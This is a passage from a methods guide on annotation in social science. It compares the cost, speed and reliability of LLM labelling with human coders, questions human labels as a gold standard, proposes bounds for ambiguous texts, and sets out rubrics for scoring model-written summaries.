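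| Source | Task | Coders | Price per coding | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues, April 2026 | Hostility in TikTok comments | Crowd workers, £9 an hour | About $0.05 | About 370 comments an hour |
| Donhauser and colleagues, May 2026 | Opinions in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers, £9 an hour | About £0.14 (£0.41 for three) | Two days per study |
| Same | Same | Students | Course credit | Several weeks |
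| Same | Same | One expert, a PhD student | None given | Several hours to review 1,000 sentences that already had labels |
| *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment*, June 2026 | Emotion in song lyrics | Annotators, A$25 an hour | About A$0.21 | 120 lines an hour |
| Hartmann, November 2026 | Meaning of "they" | Crowd workers, £15 an hour | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable label | 50–100 comments an hour |
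| Same | Same | Local students | $0.69 | 50–100 comments an hour |

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. The TikTok comments had a median length of 14 words, and coders answered two yes-or-no questions about each. Hartmann's coders had to work out who a pronoun referred to, and sometimes had to open the Reddit thread to do it. Hartmann also excluded workers who scored below chance on the comments that required opening the thread, and then kept only the better half of the rest. That left 18 of 41 crowd workers, but all 41 had to be paid.

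A test set can cost more per comment than the labelled dataset as a whole. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for 5,000 labelled comments, an average of about 8 cents each. Coders labelled 3,800 of those only once, because they were meant for training a classifier. The other 1,200 were the test set and had three or six codings each. If the wages and fees are divided evenly among all the codings, the test set cost roughly $250, or 21 cents a comment.

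Miscounting the codings per text can also make a budget badly wrong. *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation* puts the cost of human annotation for 42,000 lines at A$87,500. At the paper's stated pace and wage, that would pay for ten codings per line, but the paper describes only three, which would cost A$26,250.

Time may be a tighter limit than money. At Hartmann's pace, double coding 500 texts takes 10 to 20 hours. Measuring recall to within 5 points for a label that applies to one text in ten requires 2,460 texts, which would take about 50 to 100 hours to double code.

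### What the model charges

Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, with separate rates for input and output. Reasoning before the answer usually counts as output. The table shows standard prices in late 2026, taken from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, an earlier OpenAI price list, and Anthropic's pages *Pricing*, *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*. The last column assumes a codebook of 2,000 tokens, a post of 100 tokens, and a total of 520 tokens for the reasoning and answer.

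| Models | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of labelling 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $37.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $9.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.47 |

Anthropic charges half price for large batches that can wait, and OpenAI also has a half-price tier. Taking a majority vote over five runs costs five times as much as a single run. Long prompts also raise the cost. Donhauser and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens per sentence and estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $0.36 a sentence, not far below the price of three crowd workers. With the same allowance, a model they hosted themselves cost at most $0.0025 a sentence.

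Shorter tasks cost less. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) measured the cost of running 19 LLMs on 18 labelling tasks in September. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, cost $0.04 to $0.50 per 1,000 items when a hosting company ran them, while closed models cost $0.12 to $7.90.

Much of the cost of labelling with a language model comes from resending the codebook with every text. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, estimate that labelling 100,000 tweets on four variables with a mid-priced model costs about $337 if each request covers one tweet and one variable. Putting 25 tweets and all four variables in each request reduces this to below $50. Six of the eight models they tested lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with up to 100 tweets per request, but two small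 OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points at the largest batch sizes. Researchers should therefore choose the number of texts per request before the final test. Prompt caching, a discount for text that the provider has recently processed, also reduces the cost of resending the codebook, while still allowing one text per request.

### A test that cost $106.06

Stanford RCpedia's *LLM Benchmarks for Researchers*, a July 2026 guide for Stanford's researchers, describes a test of how well 18 models extracted data from 35 scanned newspaper pages. The pages contained printed television listings, which stood in for old census tables and financial ledgers. The team began with six tasks: finding the newspaper's name, its date, the weekday the listings covered, the date they covered, the first channel and the first programme. Running every model once on every page and task takes 3,780 runs. The team made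 several passes and added two tasks, which asked for all the channels and all the times, bringing the total to 11,138 runs. These cost $106.06, or just under a cent each.

Averaged over all the models, scores ranged from 99% for the newspaper's name and 95% for its date to 42.7% for the date of the listings. The grid did not include the listings' date, so a model had to work it out from the newspaper's date and the weekday above the listings, and the prompt did not tell it to do so.

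Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 78.6%. OpenAI's o1, the most expensive model, cost almost five times as much and scored 58%. Newer models have replaced both, so the ranking is of little use now, but the result is a good reason to include cheap models in any comparison.

Some low scores came from the scoring rule. In two versions of the first-programme prompt, the team told the models never to guess and to return an empty value if the text was illegible. On one version, GPT-5 followed these instructions and scored 0%, while models that guessed wrong got partial credit for any letters that happened to match.

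The $106.06 covers only the model fees. It excludes the staff time spent writing prompts, building the software and reading the errors, the university servers that ran the jobs, and transcription by hand. Six tasks on 35 pages need 210 correct answers, and the team kept a separate set of answers for each version of a prompt because a reworded question can have a different right answer. With only 35 pages, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 246 pages, or seven times as much transcription.

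### When does the model save money?

Suppose, for illustration, that double coding costs $1 a text, the model costs 1 cent a label, and preparing and testing prompts costs $300. The $1 is within the range researchers reported in 2026, and 1 cent is about the price of a label from a mid-priced model in the table above. Writing the codebook costs the same either way, so it is left out of the comparison.

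Coding N texts by hand costs $N. With the model, the researchers still double code 500 texts to validate it, so they pay $500 + $300 + $0.01 × N. The two costs are equal when

N = (validation texts × human price + preparation) / (human price − model price) = 800 / 0.99 ≈ 808

The model is therefore cheaper above about 810 texts. For a corpus of 40,000, it would cost $1,200 instead of $40,000. If a rare category requires 2,460 validation texts, the break-even point moves to 2,760 / 0.99, or about 2,790. (The correction for small corpora would bring that down to about 1,040, but the researchers would then be coding 70% of the corpus by hand to save almost nothing.)

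Other assumptions move the point as well.

| What changes | Model is cheaper above |
|---|---|
| Nothing: 500 validation texts | 810 texts |
| The model costs 10 cents a label | 890 texts |
| The model has only an even chance of passing its test | 1,120 texts |
| By hand, the researchers would double code only 500 texts and single code the rest at 50 cents | 1,120 texts |
| The first test fails, and a revised prompt needs 500 new test texts | 1,310 texts |
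| Coding costs 21 cents a text and the model 0.1 cents, as for the TikTok comments | 1,940 texts |
| A rare category needs 2,460 validation texts | 2,790 texts |

The model's price has little effect on the break-even point. Hartmann argues that today's fees understate the true cost, because AI companies sell below cost and the fees leave out environmental damage, but even a tenfold increase moves the break-even point by only about 80 texts. The size of the validation set matters far more. Cheap coders also raise the break-even point, because the model then saves less per text while the $300 of preparation stays the same.

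If the model fails the test, the researchers have to code the corpus by hand. The validation texts are part of that corpus and count towards the hand coding, so the researchers lose only the $300 and a few dollars in fees.

*A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation* reaches a similar conclusion for a more elaborate system, in which people check the lines that are hard for the model. It estimates that setup would cost more than it saves for fewer than 1,000 lines, and that the break-even point is between 1,000 and 10,000. Researchers with a few hundred texts may as well code them all by hand, and then they won't need to validate a model.

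### What money does not solve

Some labels are hard to get at any price because few people can read medieval handwriting or judge a biopsy, and those who can have other work. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) describes ways to use less of their time. In a study of satellite images, a model's stated uncertainty helped reduce the need for expert annotators. In another study, models extracted greenhouse-gas figures from company reports and non-experts settled many of the doubtful cases. A test set built this way is cheaper, but people who see a model's answer first no longer label independently. In a further experiment, Beck found that people were less likely to correct a suggested label if they had to supply the right value when they flagged an error.

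Languages with few available coders pose a similar problem. Zaghouani (2026), in *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs*, points out that researchers turn to LLMs because good human labels are hard to obtain in many languages, yet they need those labels to validate the models and correct their errors. Testing in English instead is not adequate, because it could miss the errors that matter. Zaghouani cites research in which models handled Arab and Western names and foods more equally when tested in English than in Arabic.

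Confidentiality limits which models and which coders a project can use. A hospital that won't send patient notes to an AI company won't post them on a crowdsourcing site either, so the few staff with permission to read them have to do the coding. Contracts can remove some of the obstacles to using a model. Stanford's researchers use commercial models through a gateway covered by agreements on how vendors use and retain data, and the vendors do not train on it. OpenAI charges 10% more to process data in a chosen region, and Anthropic charges the same premium to keep processing in the United States. But a vendor contract doesn't change the terms of consent if interviewees agreed that only the research team would read their words.

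Researchers may also be allowed to use texts or images that they cannot publish, because of copyright, a platform's terms or the risk of identifying someone. Hartmann removed account names, dates and links from the published Reddit comments, but a web search for a comment's exact wording could still lead to the person who wrote it. If a team can't share its texts at all, nobody else can rerun the test or reuse the labels, so the next team has to pay for its own.

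### Does running a model locally help?

Researchers who run a model on their own computers don't have to send confidential texts to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. If they use an open-weight model through a hosting company, they still send the texts out, as they would with a closed model.

Open-weight models can be good enough. The most accurate model in Hartmann's study was the open-weight Kimi K3, which got 94.5% of the pronouns right, against 86.2% for a majority vote of the human coders. Results on the TikTok comments were more mixed. Hakimi and colleagues ran Qwen3.5 on their own graphics processors and used its labels to train a smaller classifier. That classifier did about as well as one trained on human labels, but worse than one trained on GPT-5.2's labels. Qwen3.5 also marked 31% of the comments as hostile, compared with 22% for GPT-5.2, and ran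 out of space before giving a valid answer for 136 comments.

Running a model locally shifts the expense from fees to hardware and people who can maintain it. Hartmann recommends that universities host open-weight models for their researchers, but expects this to cost more than the commercial fees in the study. University hosting seems the most practical arrangement for confidential work, since few research groups could keep a large model running on their own. It doesn't ease the shortage of experts or of coders who know a particular language, and a local model still needs a labelled dataset.

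### What researchers learn by labelling

Coding by hand also shows researchers which cases their definition of a construct doesn't settle. Stanford RCpedia suggests transcribing five to ten images first. In its own data, one TV listing read "Baywatch Hawaii", followed by an episode title and codes for repeats and captions, and the team had to decide how much of this to count as the programme's name.

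In a pilot, Hakimi and colleagues asked coders a single question, whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, and agreement was very low (a kappa of 0.175). They then split it into two questions, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. Agreement improved, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about the second question. The same change also improved the model's prompt. Given the single question, GPT-5.2 marked 30% of comments as hostile instead of 22%. Classifiers trained on the model's labels clearly beat those trained on human labels only when the labels came from the two-question version.

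Hartmann discovered a flaw in the labelling instructions because coders broke one of the rules. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but also said that statements about all members of a group were generic. Many coders chose "generic" for these words and explained why in their comments. Hartmann concluded that the scheme was inconsistent and revised it. Accepting these answers would have raised the better coders' average score only from 78.5% to 79.7%, so Hartmann would have been unlikely to notice the problem from the scores alone. The models tended to apply the instructions as written, so a researcher using only models could easily have kept the faulty rule.

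## Are human labels a sound standard?

When a coder marks a post as an appeal to authority and the model does not, the model may be wrong, the coder may be wrong, or the post and the codebook may allow both labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean point out in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) that a comparison with a single reference label cannot distinguish these cases, because all three produce the same mismatch.

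Researchers usually count every mismatch between the model's labels and the human labels as the model's error, and readers often can't judge whether that is fair. The 27 papers that Desai and colleagues examined often left out the coders' expertise. Five gave no measure of agreement among the coders who supplied the reference labels, and others reported only low or moderate agreement.

### How coders' mistakes affect the model's score

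If 40 of 400 posts actually appeal to purity, and the coders find 36 of them but wrongly mark 9 others, the coders are right about 97% of the posts. A perfect model would mark exactly the 40 true ones. It would match only 36 of the coders' 45 purity labels, so its measured recall would be 80% and its measured precision 90%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model misses one purity post in five.

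Mistakes that a model shares with the coders raise its score. A model that repeated all 13 of the coders' mistakes would score 100% and beat the perfect model. Even a few errors in the reference can therefore change which model looks best. *SynthAVE* (2026), a set of machine-made labels for e-commerce, has an estimated error rate of 2.1%, and its documentation advises users to treat differences of a couple of points between systems as unresolved.

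Having two coders helps a little. Suppose each labels 90% of posts correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of posts (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that labels 95% correctly, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, will agree with each of them on 86%. So a model that agrees with the coders more often than they agree with each other may be more accurate than either.

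Researchers can check whether human labels are correct only where they have an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's reading, and most constructs in social science have no such answer. Törnberg (2024), in *Large language models outperform expert coders and supervised classifiers*, used a task that does have one, guessing a politician's party from a single message on X/Twitter. GPT-4 was more accurate than experts and crowd workers in all 11 countries, and got 93.4% right in the United States. Scoring GPT-4 against the experts' guesses would have counted its correct answers as errors wherever the experts were wrong.

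### Fourteen published studies, coded again

Nakamura and colleagues therefore did not treat anyone's labels as the truth. They measured how well different people's labels agree with one another and with models' labels, then checked whether the same texts are difficult for both people and models.

They took one yes-or-no label from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, and drew 100 random texts per study. Few such studies publish their coding instructions, so the team wrote a codebook for each from the published article, with help from GPT-5.5. The three authors, all doctoral students in political science, labelled the texts independently. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts using the same codebooks.

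The students' agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric in parliament. The table divides the tasks into the seven with an alpha above 0.4 and the seven below. Its last two rows show disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered "yes". This value is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly.

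| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the students | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between students and each model, leaving out Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one student when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
| The same when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when the students are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
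| The same when the students are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The models agree with the students about as well as the students agree with one another, and both do worse on the same tasks. When two students disagree over a yes-or-no label, the third always breaks the tie, so the models matched the majority label on 66% of the texts that split the students. If most splits came from one student's slip on an easy text, the models would nearly always have matched the other two. Many of these texts must therefore be hard to label.

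On average, crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did. The team recruited 165 people in the United States and gave each 20 texts from one study, 10 on which the models agreed most and 10 on which they agreed least. Alpha averaged 0.20 between crowd workers and students, and 0.33 between models and students on the same texts. The models were closer to the students in 11 of the 14 studies. Once the analysis allowed for differences between tasks, crowd workers' education, political knowledge, news habits and time spent on the survey did not predict their agreement with the students.

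The team also tried to improve the codebook for one task, which was to label whether advice to American leaders during Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The new version had clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with the students. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them.

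Some of the students' improvement may come from practice, because they labelled the same 100 texts a second time, using a codebook that their own team had revised. Crowd workers had no such advantage, but their agreement with one another also improved, from an alpha of 0.05 to 0.36, although only 10 and 12 people worked on the two versions. So the revised codebook probably explains a good part of the gain.

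### Objections to the comparison

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that recent models and attentive people are "observationally equivalent" as coders, and that annotation quality alone gives researchers little reason to prefer people. The importance of this conclusion depends on how well the students coded.

The human coders had no training or practice round and did not discuss difficult cases, because discussion would have given them shared rules that the models didn't have. Nakamura and colleagues concede that a trained team would probably agree more. The difference can be large, as it was with the European Council codebook that Tai and Li describe. The study therefore compares models with careful people who have only the codebook, which is a lower standard than many research teams expect of their coders.

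Low agreement on half the tasks also gives the models a low standard to meet. Nakamura and colleagues reply that alpha is low partly because some labels are rare. On whether texts concerned commercial issues, for example, the students gave the same answer 90% of the time, yet alpha was 0.37. This is a good explanation for four of the tasks, but not for emotive rhetoric, where the students agreed on 53% of texts, about as often as two coin tosses would match. Also, when tasks with only 100 texts each are sorted by the students' agreement, some will land in the lower group because the students happened to agree unusually little, which makes the models look better by comparison.

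A more basic objection is that people and models may find the same texts hard and still be wrong about them. A speech might use a technical term that some readers take in its everyday sense. Students would then disagree among themselves, as would models, and the text would look ambiguous even though a specialist could label it correctly. Unanimous labels can be wrong too. Researchers at Caltech, who tested nine models on five datasets about toxicity, warn that a model may lean towards the majority's interpretation of a concept and away from the definition in the instructions. If the coders lean the same way, they and the model will agree on a label that the codebook doesn't support.

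Nakamura and colleagues ran several checks that bear on these objections. In three of the 14 studies, the original researchers had coded the same yes-or-no concept, and the students disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with one another. For two other studies, the team recruited five specialists with doctorates, who each labelled 20 texts. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that were easy for the models and 60% on texts where the models disagreed, the same rates as the students. On the difficult texts, the specialists agreed more with the crowd workers (66%) than with the students or the models (both about 56%), but this difference may be due to chance because there were so few texts.

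The team also repeated the exercise on three datasets with their own detailed codebooks. For nostalgic language in party politics, alpha was 0.56 among the original coders and 0.54 between them and GPT-5.5. For political violence in Pakistan, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed more closely with the original labels (0.64 and 0.67) than the students did (0.46). That dataset dates from 2015, so contamination could have helped the models.

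These checks make it unlikely that the three students were unusually poor coders. The specialists' results also make it less likely that expertise would settle most of the difficult texts, at least on the two topics tested. But the specialists worked from the same codebooks as everyone else, so a flaw in a codebook could have misled all the coders. Nakamura and colleagues accept that their evidence is indirect. They argue that nobody can observe the true value of most constructs, so validity has to rest on accumulated indirect evidence.

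Other studies have found differences between human and model ratings. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a person and a language model each rated fifty of another model's answers on a five-level scale. The rating model used only three levels, while one of the study's two human raters used four and the other used all five. Agreement (kappa) rose from 0.42 to 0.54 when the second person replaced the rating model. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), on the automated scoring of student essays, cites work by Weidmann and colleagues that found significant but different biases in people and LLMs. Equivalence between human and model labels on yes-or-no questions may not extend to finer scales.

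### Disagreement as information

Researchers treated disagreement among coders as useful long before LLMs. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which Nakamura and colleagues cite, Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement among attentive coders can reveal an ambiguous text or task and is not always a coding error. A majority vote hides this disagreement, because a six-to-four vote produces the same label as a ten-to-none vote.

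Nakamura and colleagues extend the idea to models. Having several models label every text costs little, and researchers can then read the texts on which the models disagree to find out which rules are missing from the codebook. They can revise the codebook until clearer instructions no longer reduce the disagreement. They should leave out models that agree with people much less than people agree with each other, since a weak model may disagree because it can't follow the instructions. Researchers can't use the texts they reviewed to estimate the model's accuracy on the whole corpus, because they chose those texts for their difficulty.

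Models often agreed about texts that divided people. On texts that split the students, disagreement among the models averaged about 0.25, roughly what would result if two of the 13 models disagreed with the rest. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, reports a more extreme case. Two people who labelled the outcomes of proposed research questions had a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading models from different companies had a kappa of 0.60 and gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence that a text is unambiguous, and it can't replace validation.

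Clearer rules can also make labels less valid. A codebook that told coders to count certain keywords would produce near-perfect agreement but might no longer measure the construct. Telling coders to answer "no" whenever they are unsure would also raise agreement, but it would make the label look rarer than it is. The best revisions settle a question the researchers had left open. For instance, *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that guidelines for coding evaluative language must state whether implicit evaluations count. It also found that LLMs did not necessarily resolve the difficulties people had with the task.

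### If people are no longer the gold standard

Nakamura and colleagues cite Bisbee and Spirling's 2026 working paper, *What to do when humans are no longer the gold standard*, among the works that question whether researchers should automatically treat human labels as free of error. They also group the paper's approach with sensitivity analyses, which test how wrong the labels would have to be, and in what pattern, to change a finding. A researcher can do such an analysis without deciding whether the coder or the model was right about each text.

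Researchers still need a reference. In their March 2025 slides, *What To Do When Your LLM is Not State of the Art*, Bisbee and Spirling still required a "gold standard" sample, but allowed a leading LLM to produce it instead of people. This is cheap, and it may be reasonable for a task like Törnberg's, where models have been more accurate than experts when checked against a known answer. For most constructs it is risky, because comparing a cheap model with a leading one can't reveal the mistakes that both make.

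Political scientists differ on how much language models have changed the role of human labels. *AI and Research Methods* (2026), a survey of LLMs in the discipline, argues that human-coded standards become less secure as models match or exceed people on some tasks, so construct validity and robustness matter more. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls a strong human-coded sample one of the best investments a researcher can make. It says researchers once needed the sample to train a model and now need it to check conclusions drawn from the model's labels. The two views are compatible if human labels are strong evidence about the construct but don't settle the correct label for every text. Nakamura and colleagues' own procedure also begins with people hand-coding a random sample.

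### Adjudication, experts and the spread of labels

Adjudication, or settling the coders' disagreements, leaves one label per text and corrects slips and misread instructions. It works less well on the hardest texts, where a second adjudicator may decide differently. In *Citations Are Late* (2026), two people labelled about 100 abstracts of papers on language technology, and their disagreements were adjudicated. A second, independent adjudication of 29 of the hardest disagreements reached the same decision on only 16. With little extra work, researchers can check how much a reference depends on the adjudicator by having two people adjudicate some of the same texts and reporting how often they agree.

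Expert coders are worth paying for when expertise can determine the right label, as in reading a biopsy. They help less when the codebook allows more than one answer. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, the five specialists disagreed with each other on the hard texts about as often as the students did, so the money spent on them would have done more good if they had helped write the rules.

The alternative is to keep every coder's label. If three of five coders call a post hostile, its "soft" label is 0.6, and a model gets 0.6 of a point for answering "hostile" and 0.4 for answering "not hostile". If coders split three to two on a fifth of the posts and are unanimous on the rest, the highest possible average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, so a model that scores 0.90 is very close to the maximum. Under a majority vote, the same model would get no points for any split post where it sided with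 the minority. Hakimi and colleagues used soft labels alongside majority votes because a majority-vote standard penalises a classifier that draws the line around hostility slightly differently.

Researchers can also show how disagreement between coders affects their results. Nakamura and colleagues describe a procedure by Egami and colleagues in which the researcher picks one coder's label at random for each text, recalculates the study's estimate, and repeats this many times. They think it suits texts that have a right label when the researcher is unsure which label that is. If two labels are both defensible, the average estimate depends on how many coders happened to favour each one.

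### Putting bounds on the answer

For texts that allow both labels, Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating the result twice. The lower bound counts every ambiguous text as "no", and the upper bound counts every ambiguous text as "yes":

lower bound = "yes" labels among unambiguous texts / all texts

upper bound = ("yes" labels among unambiguous texts + ambiguous texts) / all texts

Ambiguous texts are hard to find without reading the whole corpus. To find them, researchers have several models label every text and provisionally treat those on which the models disagree as ambiguous. People then review a random sample and correct that guess.

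Suppose a corpus has 1,000 posts, and most of the models label 160 of them as appeals to purity. The models disagree on 80 posts. Researchers review 200 random posts, so each reviewed post represents five in the corpus. They find six ambiguous posts that the models had agreed on, and two posts that the models had disagreed on even though the answer is clear.

| | Posts | Of which the models marked "purity" |
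|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 80 | 35 |
| Add ambiguous posts that the models agreed on (6 × 5) | +30 | +10 |
| Subtract clear posts that the models disagreed on (2 × 5) | −10 | −5 |
| Estimated ambiguous posts | 100 | 40 |

That leaves 160 − 40 = 120 clear purity posts. The share of purity posts therefore lies between 12% (120 / 1,000) and 22% (220 / 1,000). The majority vote alone would have given 16%, without showing that this figure depended on 100 debatable posts. The bounds are also estimates, and here the correction rests on only eight reviewed posts.

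The calculation assumes that the models label the clear posts correctly. If they don't, reviewers can record the right label for each clear post in the sample, and a fuller version of the formula adjusts for the errors. Reviewers should call a post ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a second label, because missing ambiguous posts could make the range too narrow, while marking too many only makes it wider.

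Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of climate speeches at the United Nations. That study had found that permanent members of the Security Council were more likely than other states to frame climate change as a security issue, and that small island states were less likely to. Its definition of this framing requires both the language of existential threat and a suggestion that the matter belongs to the Security Council. One speaker called climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not suggest that it was a matter for the Council. The three students reviewed 200 of the 4,525 speech segments, and 24 of those were ultimately classed as ambiguous.

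An ordinary regression on the models' labels gave fairly precise estimates, and so did a standard correction that treats human labels as the truth. The bounds were much wider, and different defensible labels for the ambiguous segments could reverse the sign of a coefficient. Some readers will find the bounds too pessimistic, because they assume that every ambiguous label shifts the estimate in the same direction, which is unlikely. The number of ambiguous segments is also a judgement, because one person made the final decision on the disputed ones. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be uninformative when ambiguity is widespread, and recommend improving the codebook first. If 12% of texts are ambiguous, the bounds on a simple share are 12 percentage points apart, which can be more than the share itself when the label is rare.

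### When people's reactions are the construct

For some constructs, human judgement is what the study measures. If researchers want to know how hostile a comment seems to German readers, those readers' reactions are the only standard for a correct label. A model does not become more accurate by labelling more consistently than they do, and a stricter codebook would only replace the readers' idea of hostility with the researchers'.

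Adjudication and majority votes can seriously distort labels when readers disagree. If each of 100 comments strikes 30% of readers as hostile, a majority vote labels none of them hostile, and a model that always answers "no" agrees with the vote perfectly. Yet an average reader would call 30 of the comments hostile. Researchers need to keep the individual labels and test whether the model predicts the share of readers who react in a given way.

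Human labels also need to come from suitable readers. Hakimi and colleagues' six coders were predominantly white and all lived in Germany, and the team did not screen them for political orientation. The team notes that a more diverse panel might have labelled contested topics differently. Six people are also too few to estimate the reaction to any single comment precisely, since a share of 30% would have a margin of error of about 37 percentage points. Averages over many comments are less affected by chance, but they still reflect only those six people's views.

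Some disagreement seems to reflect inattention rather than a difference in perception. In the two studies that the specialists also coded, the crowd workers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on texts that were easy for everyone else. Researchers can detect inattention by including a few texts with obvious answers. Crowd workers now also often use LLMs themselves, which can make their answers more alike, according to *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to discourage this. Without such precautions, researchers trying to compare a model with people's reactions may partly be comparing it with other models.

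## When can people score the model's outputs instead?

People can score a model's outputs against a rubric when a task has many acceptable answers. Such tasks include summarizing each of the immigration posts in one sentence, explaining what a joke implies about its target, and writing open-ended codes, the short phrases that qualitative researchers attach to interview passages before settling on categories.

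Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?*, gave an earlier generation of models five free-form tasks, such as explaining a figure of speech or the stereotype behind a hateful post. They had human-written reference answers for each task, but automatic measures of similarity to those references were useless. One detected no overlap in meaning, although the outputs looked good to the researchers. So they hired an expert for each task, who scored 100 to 400 outputs from 1 to 5 without knowing where they came from. The best models matched or beat the human references on faithfulness, relevance, coherence and fluency.

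Ziems and colleagues also ranked the answers themselves, because crowd workers had been too inconsistent in a pilot. The best model beat the human reference in 39% to 68% of comparisons, depending on the task. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but similarity to the references still stops measuring quality once a model writes better answers than the references.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three trained coders and five models apply a fixed codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. A message could have several codes. The average overlap (the codes both had used, divided by all the codes either had used) was 0.52 between two coders but only 0.30 between a coder and a model. By that measure, the models did clearly worse. An education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who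 had produced them. In the 515 human–model pairs where the researcher had a preference, they chose the human set 51.5% of the time.

Results varied widely around the average, both by model and by code. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%. When only the model or only the coder had applied the code for inquiry and deep questions, the expert upheld 65% of the models' uses and 23% of the coders'. For tiered scaffolding, which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the expert upheld 27% of the models' uses and 86% of the coders'.

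These results all rest on one expert's judgement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have agreed with the coders. The comparison may also favour whoever applies more codes, since it is easier to accept a code on the screen than to think of a missing one. The three highest-ranked models applied 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for the coders.

### A rubric and a pass rule

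For the one-sentence summaries, a short rubric could look like this:

| Criterion | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The post supports everything in the summary | A minor detail is not in the post | The summary gives the author a stance or reason that the post does not express |
| Complete | It includes the author's stance and main reason | It includes the stance but only a lesser reason | It leaves out the stance, or gives no reason although the post does |
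| Clear | A reader can understand it without the post | It takes a second reading | A reader needs the post to understand it |

A rater passes a summary if they give it 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for each of the other criteria. Adding up the points instead would let a high score for clarity make up for a low one for faithfulness. Three raters score each summary, and it passes overall if at least two of them pass it. The annotation setup passes if the 95% confidence interval for the share of passing summaries lies entirely above 85%. With 200 random summaries, at least 180 must pass.

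Suppose a post reads, "My grandparents waited nine years for their papers. Letting people jump the queue is an insult to them." The summary "The author opposes queue-jumping because it is unfair to those who waited" gets full marks. "The author opposes immigration because newcomers take jobs" gets 0 for faithfulness. "The author's grandparents waited a long time for their papers" is faithful but gets 0 for completeness.

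The same rubric works for an extracted explanation, such as the words that led the model to mark a post as an appeal to purity. The explanation is "faithful" if its words appear in the post and support the label, and "complete" if it includes the strongest passage.

The researchers finalise the prompt before they draw the 200 summaries. If they are comparing two prompts or models, they hide which one produced each summary, shuffle the order and remove any formatting that could reveal the source. Including some summaries written by people also helps. If raters pass only 88% of those, a model that reaches 87% is doing well, even if the original target was higher.

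Raters need practice on other outputs before they score the final test. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, recommend working in rounds, much as coders do when they refine a codebook. Two or three experts judge a first group of items together, then rate each new group independently and update their rules. Once agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, stays above a target such as 0.8 for two or three groups, Baltes and colleagues allow a single rater to continue. Keeping several raters for the final test is safer, because nobody would notice if a lone rater became more lenient.

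Alpha can be low when most outputs pass, just as it can when a label is rare. If two raters each pass 90% of the summaries and give the same verdict on 90%, alpha is only about 0.44. The low value is still a useful warning, because each rater accepted half of the summaries the other rejected. Researchers should report both alpha and the percentage agreement.

None of this is especially cheap. Three raters who spend two minutes on each of 200 summaries need 20 hours, not counting practice.

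### When the criteria are vague

*Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) used a more ambitious rubric for open-ended codes from interviews about well-being at work. It has eight criteria, including clarity, relevance to the research question and potential for developing themes, each scored from 1 to 4. Codes get a 4 for clarity if they are "exceptionally clear, specific, and unambiguous" and a 3 if they are "mostly clear and specific". Two sensible raters could easily choose differently, and the model's average clarity score of 2.94 is hard to interpret.

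Before using the rubric, four experienced researchers compared human and model codes for 24 interview passages without knowing which were which. They chose the codes that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question, so each choice combined two criteria. They preferred the model's codes in 58 of 95 choices, or 61%. But one of them chose the model's codes for 20 of 23 passages and another for 10 of 24. Agreement between their individual votes was barely better than chance (an alpha of about 0.12), so the 61% depends heavily on who the raters were.

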